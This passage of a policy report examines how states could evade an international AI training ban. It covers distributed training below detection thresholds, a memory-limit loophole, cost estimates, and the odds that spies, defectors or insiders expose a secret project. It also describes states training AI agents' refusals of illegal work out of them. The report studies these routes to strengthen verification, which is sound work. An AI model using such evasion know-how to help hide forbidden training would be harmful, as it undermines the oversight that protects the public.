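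Running a finished model takes chips as well. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A few chips are enough for a state that wants one copy to answer a few questions, but running thousands of copies for research or military planning takes thousands of times as much hardware. According to Rahman, the compute developers use to run a model over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of the compute used to train it. Better training methods could therefore shrink the training site below the detection floor while the site that runs the model remains above it.

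### Training one model at many sites

A project can also get below the detection floor by dividing its chips among many small sites. The difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, over connections that carry at least 400 gigabits a second. A 100-megabit internet connection is 4,000 times slower. For a model with 72 billion parameters, sending one complete update at 32 bits per parameter would take

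(72 × 10^9 × 32) ÷ 10^8 ≈ 23,000 seconds

or more than six hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

Newer methods greatly reduce this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares only its largest changes, in compressed form, to be averaged with those from the other sites. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of about 146. At 100 megabits a second, a participant could send its update in under three minutes.

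The table lists the largest internet-based runs that Lidin and colleagues discuss, plus a later one. The compute figures use a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per training token (a word or piece of a word).

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29% |
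| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3% |

Covenant-72B was the largest scattered training run when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. The model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), although Meta had trained its model in a data center on nearly twice as much text. That shows scattered training works, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B.

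Each Covenant participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s. Pluralis-8B needed much less from each contributor. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections, trained it in 40 days. Machines could join or leave at any time, and the run still reached 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster. A chip register that covers only specialized AI chips would miss most of that hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade, outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically if distributed training keeps scaling up.

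### What scattered training costs

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to estimate how much training an evader could do in up to two years, using sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents each and 100-megabit connections. The last column below gives the compute that a well-planned run in one data center would need to produce an equally good model.

| Target | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent central run |
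|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Breaking the strictest ban would take two rooms of chips and a long time. A scattered run a hundred times larger would cost about 2,400 times as much, and the resulting model would be only as good as one from a central run a fifth of the size.

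Compression causes little of this loss, about 1% in the simulator. Working for many steps between exchanges adds another 2% to 10%. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging. Copies trained on different data change in different ways, and their average may be worse than any of them. With many copies, this can waste as much as 85% of the computing.

Memory is the other constraint. Each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model, so small sites can train only small models. An evader can train a small model on more text, but each addition improves it less. Splitting one model across several sites allows a larger model, but the sites then have to exchange intermediate results over slow connections throughout training.

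The simulator's settings come from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, so its results for thousands of sites are very uncertain. Rahman thinks most of the extrapolations understate the evader's chances. Some other assumptions favor the evader, such as an unlimited supply of good training data.

### Catching a scattered run

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies a loophole in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which limits unregistered clusters to the computing power of 16 H100s but does not limit their memory. Fifty older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but about three times the memory (4,000 gigabytes against 1,280). An evader could therefore use A100s to train a much larger model at each unregistered site. The paper proposes also requiring registration for clusters with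 more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

That limit would allow only 16 A100s at a site. It would cut the largest model that fits at one site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and the evader would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. The cost would rise much less because each site would be smaller. As a rough check, five sites with 16 A100s each would have 80 chips, 60% more than the 50 at the single site they replace. According to MIRI's summary, the limit "nearly doubles" the evader's cost. In Rahman's full paper, published a month later, the increase is roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

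A 50% higher price wouldn't deter many governments. The extra sites matter more, since somebody has to buy the chips, rent the rooms and visit each site to make repairs. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a project could stay secret, partly because it expects tens of thousands of sites, each with visiting technicians. But in Rahman's simulation, 10^25 FLOP takes only 34 sites before the memory limit is applied. Five times as many would be 170, which one trusted maintenance team might manage over two years. MIRI's argument is much stronger for projects at 10^26 FLOP and above.

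Monitoring internet traffic probably wouldn't reveal scattered training. A site in a 10^25 FLOP run could use less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average American upload speed, and the operator could disguise its traffic pattern. Slowing everyone's internet to 10 megabits a second would raise the cost of that run from $31 million to about $2.8 billion, but Rahman rejects this as politically unrealistic. A state could also give its own sites faster connections.

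Rahman instead recommends chip registers, memory limits, whistleblower programs and challenge inspections, backed by ordinary intelligence work. An inspector who finds one site may find evidence that leads to the others. But some newer training methods allow a run to continue after losing a few sites, so inspectors should visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

Rahman rates two of these measures lower against states than against private evaders. Whistleblower programs drop from high to low, and chip registers from high to medium. Memory limits and challenge inspections get a medium rating against both. An evading state that controls the chip supply also runs the register and can license the small sites as something else. It would have little reason to scatter its chips unless it feared exposure by satellites more than exposure by its own technicians.

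### The enforcement breaking point

As training needs fewer chips, some controls stop working before others. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a policy stops working.

By the earlier conversions, a site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellite searches can detect, can do roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If a ban's threshold is lower than that, a state can break the ban within three months at a site that satellites may miss. The proposed thresholds of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP are both lower.

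A ban threshold of 10^27 FLOP is above the breaking point for now. If governments halved the threshold every 8 months to keep pace with efficiency gains, it would fall to the breaking point in 40 months. An evader that trained for two years at the same site could do about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold would fall to that level in only 16 months.

A lower threshold affects the monitoring of known data centers less because this monitoring works chip by chip. It becomes more expensive, since more owners have enough chips to break the rule, but inspectors still know where to look. Tracking new chips also remains workable, although stealing enough of them in transit gets easier as the number needed falls.

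Controls on chip factories weaken somewhat if less advanced chips become good enough to train advanced AI, because a state might then be able to build a secret factory for them. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the data centers investigators would be looking for by then, so the search for data centers would still fail before the factory controls did.

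Their analysis covers only specialized AI chips. Barnett writes that controlling compute would probably become infeasible altogether once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. Going from 100,000 chips to one takes 16.6 halvings, or 11 years at 8 months per halving and 33 years at 24 months. An extrapolation that long deserves little trust, and there may be a limit to how little compute such a model can need.

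### Whether the controller gains more than others

The order in which these controls fail helps the controller more than other evaders. The controller runs the two that last longest, while outsiders depend on the search for hidden sites. Once that search stops working, the controller could still catch most other cheaters, but outsiders would have little chance of catching the controller with satellites.

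A controller could also have better methods than anyone else if its inspectors could read every company's training code, because it could combine the best methods from all of them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need to reach a given ability, while improvements that all developers shared came to only 7.5 times over the period it covers. The 61-fold gap is an extreme, but even a fourfold private advantage would halve the compute needed twice, which is worth 16 months of progress if the halving time, h, is 8 months.

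If the controller also decided which research could be published, it could keep new methods from its rivals and pass them to its secret project. Officials could say they were preventing dangerous knowledge from spreading, which might also be true. Other states would probably overestimate how many chips the controller needed, because they would be working from published methods. For example, they might search for a site with 10,000 chips when the real one had 2,500.

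Restricting research would hurt the controller too, because secret projects draw on work by people all over the world who don't know they are helping. If those people stopped publishing or left the field, the controller would have to replace them with a small group sworn to secrecy and whatever help AI could give. Epoch AI's test suggests that AI alone couldn't yet replace them. A controller would do better to let research continue and require companies to report their results to it privately, so other governments should be suspicious of a rule that sends all results to one government.

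Efficiency gains could also weaken the controller's position. A state that holds most of the world's chips has a smaller advantage when a useful model takes 100 chips to train than when it takes 100,000, because many other governments could hide 100 chips. The controller may then face more secret rivals, even as its own project becomes harder to detect.

The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need a decade or more, and that estimate also depends on these rates. Methods that reduced everyone's needs equally would leave the hidden project as far behind the legal companies as before, but a method that only the hidden project had would narrow the gap.

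### Measuring the pace

An independent group could measure h by training models to the same fixed scores each year with the best published methods and recording the compute required. After one year, that compute would fall 2.8-fold if h is 8 months and 1.4-fold if it is 24, so even a fairly rough measurement could tell them apart. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 hours of H100 time, which a well-funded university could afford. The group should repeat the measurement at several scales up to 10^24 FLOP, because Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that h may differ with scale.

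The scores should cover useful skills such as programming and research as well as text prediction. The group should also count the compute used for later training and for running the model. Otherwise, a method that moved computation from training to running the model would look like an efficiency gain.

Testing what a closed project could achieve would require a different kind of trial. A team of researchers would get a fixed number of chips, current AI models and the literature up to a certain date, then work for a year without seeing anything newer. Comparing the team's methods with those published during that year would show how much a secret project loses by working alone. Running the trial with several teams, each with a different number of chips, could show how much the result depends on compute for experiments.

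The most useful measurement still missing for distributed training is how much is lost by averaging many copies of a model. An open project could measure this by training one model across 100 or more small sites and comparing the result with the same model trained in a single data center. If the loss were much smaller than Rahman assumes, a scattered run at 10^26 FLOP would need far fewer than 4,706 sites, and fewer technicians who might reveal it.

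## Whether spies, defectors and staff would reveal the project

Even a secret project that uses few chips needs people to install them and, usually, people to decide what to train on them. Those people can reveal the project, and rival intelligence services can watch them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check that states obey limits on AI research, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways to find undeclared projects. But Scher also thinks AI research is harder to detect than the weapons programs that spies have looked for. Only the chips and data centers have much of a physical footprint, and research may not need many of them.

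### What a rival service could notice

A secret project has to recruit from a small field, and people who turn down a job can describe the offer. Intelligence officers could question researchers and their friends, look for unusual payments, or pose as recruiters to see who would join an illegal project. Scher suggests similar sting operations to catch chip owners who would rent their chips to such a project.

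Researchers who stop publishing are another clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals and concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union needed its own bomb project, though Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

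Under a ban on AI research, a lack of published papers would be weaker evidence of a secret project, because law-abiding researchers would stop publishing too. A spy service would learn more by finding out where researchers went after their old jobs became illegal.

Purchases and communications can also reveal a project. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that intelligence agencies have used informants and intercepted shipments to track the trade in nuclear equipment. Intercepted messages might link a group of researchers to a particular building, but careful managers can keep staff on site and take away their phones.

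Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national intelligence services, which have decades of practice. States would also be reluctant to let an international agency spy on them. The agency would therefore depend on governments to share intelligence, and in nuclear arms control such sharing has been voluntary and inconsistent.

### How other secret programs came out

Seven secret state projects give some idea of how long such work can stay hidden. The periods in the table are approximate and, except where noted, run until the public learned of the project.

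| Project | Size | Hidden for | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,000 workers at its peak | 3 years from the public, hardly at all from Soviet spies | Spies, then a US announcement |
| Soviet germ weapons, from 1972 | Over 40,000 workers | 17 years | A defector |
| Iraq's nuclear program, from 1981 | 27,000 scientists and workers | 10 years | Inspections after a lost war |
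| Iran's Natanz plant | Room for about 50,000 centrifuges | 2 years | An exile group |
| Iran's Fordow plant | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | 2 years | Foreign intelligence |
| Syria's reactor | One reactor | 6 years | Foreign intelligence |
| China's chip-machine prototype | Thousands of engineers | 6 years | Anonymous insiders |

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, was the largest of the seven. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) uses an official personnel history to estimate that about half a million people worked on it before the war ended, many for only a few months. Security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to the official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014).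 Most of the leaks were careless talk. Even so, the public did not learn of the project until August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. The news astounded Americans, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American atomic bomb projects early. An informant in the British civil service told Moscow about Britain's 1941 decision to begin bomb research within days, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that the Soviet spy ring heard of the American project before the FBI did. *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (Merkulov, 1944), written by the head of Soviet state security, mentions important data received in 1942 and 1943 on the start of the American work. American officials did not know how badly secrecy had failed. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, recounts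 that the American project's internal history stated in 1944 that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information.

The Soviet germ-weapons program is the best evidence that a large project can stay mostly hidden in peacetime. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections, and it broke the treaty for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover, including Biopreparat, ostensibly a pharmaceutical organization. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had worked for Biopreparat, defected in 1989 and revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

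Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains how the state kept the program secret. It classified the program more highly than its nuclear weapons, because germ weapons were about to become illegal, and told very few officials about it. Even managers at Biopreparat did not learn about decisions at the top. The military documents are still secret, and much of what outsiders now know comes from Biopreparat's former staff, some of whom had picked up military secrets from colleagues at work or while relaxing.

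Iraq hid its nuclear weapons program from inspectors who were already visiting the country. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) says those inspections concentrated on declared sites and largely missed the program. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay) estimates that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a factory that had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (Wisconsin Project) reports that at least three Iraqi officials with detailed knowledge of the program fled after the war, and that one told inspectors which room held the nuclear documents.

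Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor all became known before they began operating. An Iranian exile group announced the existence of Natanz in August 2002. Western leaders exposed Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain, in September 2009, a few days after Iran admitted having a second plant. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in September 2007. Each was a large industrial building with one purpose, which probably made it easier to find than scientists spread across dozens of institutes.

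The most recent case is closer to AI. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a technology only ASML had mastered. Former ASML engineers worked on the prototype under false names and had matching identity cards. Huawei helped coordinate thousands of engineers at companies and institutes across the country, and kept its own teams apart so that few employees knew the extent of the work.

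There had been plenty of clues. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML employees since at least 2020. A Chinese institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website, and a team led by a former ASML manager filed eight patents in 18 months. Yet in April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. Foreign governments may have known more than they said. The project also broke no treaty, so its staff had less reason to object than people working on a forbidden AI model would.

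### The chance of discovery each year

A simple model turns a yearly chance of discovery into the share of projects that stay hidden:

share still hidden = (1 − yearly chance of discovery)^years

If investigators have a 20% chance of finding a project each year, it has a 33% chance of staying hidden for five years (0.8^5). If their yearly chance is 40%, that falls to 8% (0.6^5). These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

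| Chance of discovery each year | Hidden after 90 days | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 20% | 95% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 40% | 88% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

Spies are therefore a much better defense against slow projects than fast ones. To have a 95% chance of finding a project before it becomes dangerous, investigators would need a 26% chance of finding it each year if it takes ten years, as the AI Futures Project expects, but 45% if it takes five. A 90-day training run would end before most investigations began, though the hiring and preparation for it would give investigators more time.

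The table of past projects can give a very rough rate of discovery. Apart from the Manhattan Project, which its own government announced, the six projects stayed hidden for a combined total of about 43 years. Six discoveries in 43 years is about 14% a year, and at that rate 47% of projects would still be hidden after five years.

But the table contains only programs that somebody found. If a state kept a program secret until it ended and then destroyed the files, that program would not appear. Adding just two such programs, each lasting 20 years, would lower the rate to six discoveries in 83 years, or 7% a year. The rate could also be too low, because rival intelligence services often know about a program before the public does. If they learned of the six in half the time, the rate would be 28%. After five years, 70% of projects would still be hidden at the lower rate and 19% at the higher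 one.

Even that range assumes every project is equally easy to find. Suppose half of all projects are careless and face a 40% chance of discovery each year, while the other half are careful and face 5%. After five years, 43% would still be hidden, compared with 28% if every project had faced the first-year average of 22.5% each year. Nine out of ten of the projects still hidden would be careful ones, so a remaining project would have, on average, only about an 8% chance of discovery in the sixth year.

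### How many people know

Insiders are the people most likely to expose wrongdoing. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) took a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers and found that at least 90% were employees of the organization at fault. At least 87% seemed to act at least partly for moral reasons. Most of the cases involved continuing wrongdoing. Where the end date was known, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years, and a quarter of these cases lasted eight years or more. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, which is the same flaw as in the list of secret programs.

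The more people know about a secret project, the more potential informants it has. The Manhattan Project recorded 100 suspected espionage cases. If it had an average of 100,000 workers for two years, that is one case a year for every 2,000 workers. As a starting point, we can assume that each person who understands a secret AI project has the same 1-in-2,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others.

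| People who could expose the project | Chance that someone does in a year | Still hidden after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5% | 93% |
| 100 | 5% | 78% |
| 450 | 20% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 8% |

By this reckoning, whether a project has 100 or 1,000 insiders matters more than almost anything else about it. But the Soviet case is a reason to doubt these numbers. By one estimate, the germ-weapons program had 9,000 scientists, and it ran for 17 years before the first major defection. That is one major defection in about 150,000 scientist-years, 75 times lower than the assumed rate. Many of the scientists probably didn't know enough to expose much, and Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad. A state that divides up its work and restricts travel could perhaps keep a project of 1,000 people hidden for decades.

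AI researchers might be more willing to talk than weapons scientists were. Scher and colleagues point out that people secretly working on superintelligence may be afraid of it themselves. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that many potential sources are conflicted about their AI work, and advises recruiters to appeal to these doubts as well as to money or national loyalty.

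Governments can also use fear of a rival. The KGB told Soviet germ-weapons scientists in briefings that the United States was running its own program, so the Soviet Union needed one too. The United States had in fact ended its program. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude, but they had little way to check. A government with a secret AI project could tell its staff that a rival was already cheating, which would be easy to believe under a treaty with weak inspections.

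Retaliation also keeps people quiet. At least 57% of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied suffered it, and 13% received death threats. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project would produce no fine to share, so a foreign government would have to pay. Informants might care more about asylum for their families than about the money.

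Investigators could also interview people who don't want to talk. Baker and colleagues note that employees may reveal a violation by accident. Better lie detectors might help. Mulligan cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. If investigators used such a system on 10,000 officials, ten of whom were lying, it would probably flag all ten along with about 200 honest ones. The results could help investigators choose whom to interview again, but would not prove that any particular official had lied.

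### Knowing about a project and proving it

A rival intelligence service may know about a project and say nothing, because publishing what it knows could expose its source. It may also be unable to convince anyone else. After Israel bombed the Syrian reactor, the United States took more than seven months to publish its intelligence. Syria consistently denied that the building was a reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency took until 2011 to conclude that it very likely was.

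Governments have good reason to be skeptical of defectors' stories. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States told the United Nations about mobile germ-weapons laboratories, relying heavily on an Iraqi defector who later admitted inventing them. Mulligan warns that a fabricator can now use a language model to write plausible reports and create false photographs and documents to support them.

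A secret training project would be especially hard to prove through human sources, since much of the evidence would be computer files. A defector might bring training logs, which are easy to fake. A copy of the trained model would be better evidence, because experts could test whether it was more capable than any model its owner had declared. They would still have to establish who had trained it, and when.

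A tip is much more useful if someone can follow it up. The defector who named the room in Baghdad told inspectors where to look, and they could enter the building because the United Nations had imposed inspections on Iraq after it lost a war. If a similar tip concerned an American or Chinese military base, the government could refuse to let anyone in. Other governments might then have to decide whether to leave the agreement or threaten force because of a spy's report that they couldn't show their own citizens.

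### How much doubt governments accepted in 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over almost the same question in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

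The chance of finding a secret bomb test depended on both the number of inspections and the information used to choose the sites. Suppose that seismographs recorded 70 doubtful tremors in a year (an invented figure) and one was a bomb test. If inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would have a 10% chance of finding the test and three would have about a 4% chance. If other intelligence had narrowed the list to ten sites, the chances would be 70% and 30%.

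Daley says that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Both also reflected the risk that inspectors would spy. The governments never agreed on a number, and they also disagreed about procedure and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

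An AI agreement would involve a similar judgment. One government might accept a 20% yearly chance of finding a cheater because it expects a secret project to take ten years, while another that expects it to take three might demand far more access. Daley argues that better monitoring could make agreement harder, because AI tools that find violations can also extract other secrets from what inspectors see. In 1963 the governments could exempt the kind of test they couldn't verify and still ban the rest. But a ban on training would lose much of its value if it exempted small or military sites, for the same reasons that those sites are hard to check.

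### When the suspect runs the inspections

A controller has a lawful reason to employ the people a secret project needs. Its inspectorate would hire AI researchers to read training code, chip engineers to look for tampering and data center technicians to check equipment. It could also buy chips to test its monitoring methods and classify the results so that cheaters couldn't learn from them. A foreign analyst who discovered that 200 AI researchers had moved to a government laboratory couldn't tell from that alone whether the controller was running a secret project, because an honest controller would hire them too.

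This also lets a controller postpone the illegal part. Allison and Herzog describe three strategies for a state that wants nuclear weapons: building up its abilities under legal cover, working in secret, or racing openly for a bomb. A controller could lawfully assemble the staff, methods and chips and start forbidden training only at the end, so there would be no violation to report before then. If the yearly chance of discovery were 20%, it would have an 84% chance of finishing a 290-day training run unnoticed.

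The controlling state's position would also help it contain whistleblowers. Half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported the problem inside their own organization, and most turned to outsiders only later. In the controlling state's inspectorate, that first report might go to an official who was protecting the project and could reassign the employee or bring charges under secrecy law. A second government's reporting office would be safer, but contacting it might be a crime.

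Rival services would probably watch the controller more closely than any other organization. Its register and inspection reports would be worth stealing even if it were honest, and a spy who got in to steal them might come across the secret project. The Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project while the two countries were allies. But secrecy can also protect spies. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023) reports that US officials suspected the Manhattan Project chemist Clarence Hiskey and the Soviet officer Arthur Adams of spying, but worried that arresting them would draw attention to the bomb.

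Staff might be a greater danger to a controller than to other evaders, because people who join an inspectorate to prevent dangerous AI are more likely than most to object if they find their employer building it. Government secrecy has not stopped objectors before. Of Beri and Baker's cases, 43% involved government organizations, and three involved the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service. An authoritarian controller would have less to fear from newspapers and courts, though its officials could still defect.

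Leaders could make a secret project riskier for themselves by telling staff in advance to disobey any order to join one. Scher cites a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader who intended to cheat could issue the same order to deceive others, but every official who later heard of the project would then have written instructions to report it.

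### If AI agents do most of the work

All these estimates assume that a project needs people. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Secret projects would then need compute but hardly any researchers. Scher also cites Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, though testing ideas at full scale takes far more.

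In the model above, replacing 900 of 1,000 insiders with AI agents would cut the yearly chance of exposure from 39% to 5%. The project's chance of staying secret for five years would rise from 8% to 78%. The project would also no longer need a hiring campaign, which could leave evidence, and foreign intelligence services would have fewer people to approach.

AI can't yet replace a good research team, and even if it could, the project would still need technicians to install and repair chips, guards to keep visitors out, and officials to approve the budget. Many of these people wouldn't need to know what the chips were computing. A small training run might need only a few dozen people who knew, and the state could choose them for their loyalty.

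AI agents might refuse to take part in the project, or leave evidence of it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could design AI systems to refuse work that violates international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. Such refusals would hinder a private group that rents its AI from a company. But a state with its own copy of a model could try to train the refusal out of it, and would control the computer logs that might contain evidence.

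AI would also help the state guard the remaining staff. Mulligan describes how cameras and pattern recognition could follow suspected foreign intelligence officers day and night and spot a brief meeting in the street, which used to take teams of people. Foreign services would have similar tools for analyzing intercepted messages and travel records. But a project with thirty people and little outside communication would give those tools less to analyze, so the state probably has the advantage.

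### Evidence that would narrow the range

Declassified files could be the easiest way to improve estimates of how often secret programs are discovered. For each known program, historians could record when a rival service first had a credible report, when it became confident and when the public found out. Those dates would distinguish detection from public proof. Intelligence agencies would also have to release the dates of their failures, or the record would overstate how well they detect secret programs.

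Researchers could look for the missing programs in the archives of fallen governments, perhaps starting with East Germany and Iraq, and list every large secret project, whether or not foreigners had known about it. The sample would still favor states that lost power, but it would include secrets kept until the government fell. Researchers should also record how many people understood each project, because total employment is a poor guide to how many could have exposed it.

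Governments could also run exercises in which one team recruits AI researchers for a mock secret project, with a cover story and a realistic budget, while a separate intelligence team tries to find it without knowing who is involved. Repeating the exercise with 30, 100 and 300 recruits would show how much the number of recruits affects the chance of discovery. But if the true discovery rate were 20% a year, ten one-year exercises would produce only two discoveries on average, so it would take dozens of exercises to distinguish a 20% rate from a 40% rate with much confidence.

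The staffing requirement is easier to measure. A small team with current AI agents could try to reproduce a known model at 10^24 FLOP and log every task that needed a person, including repairs. If thirty people could do it, the low discovery rates in the staffing table would apply. The test would need repeating with each new generation of AI, since the number of people needed could fall quickly.
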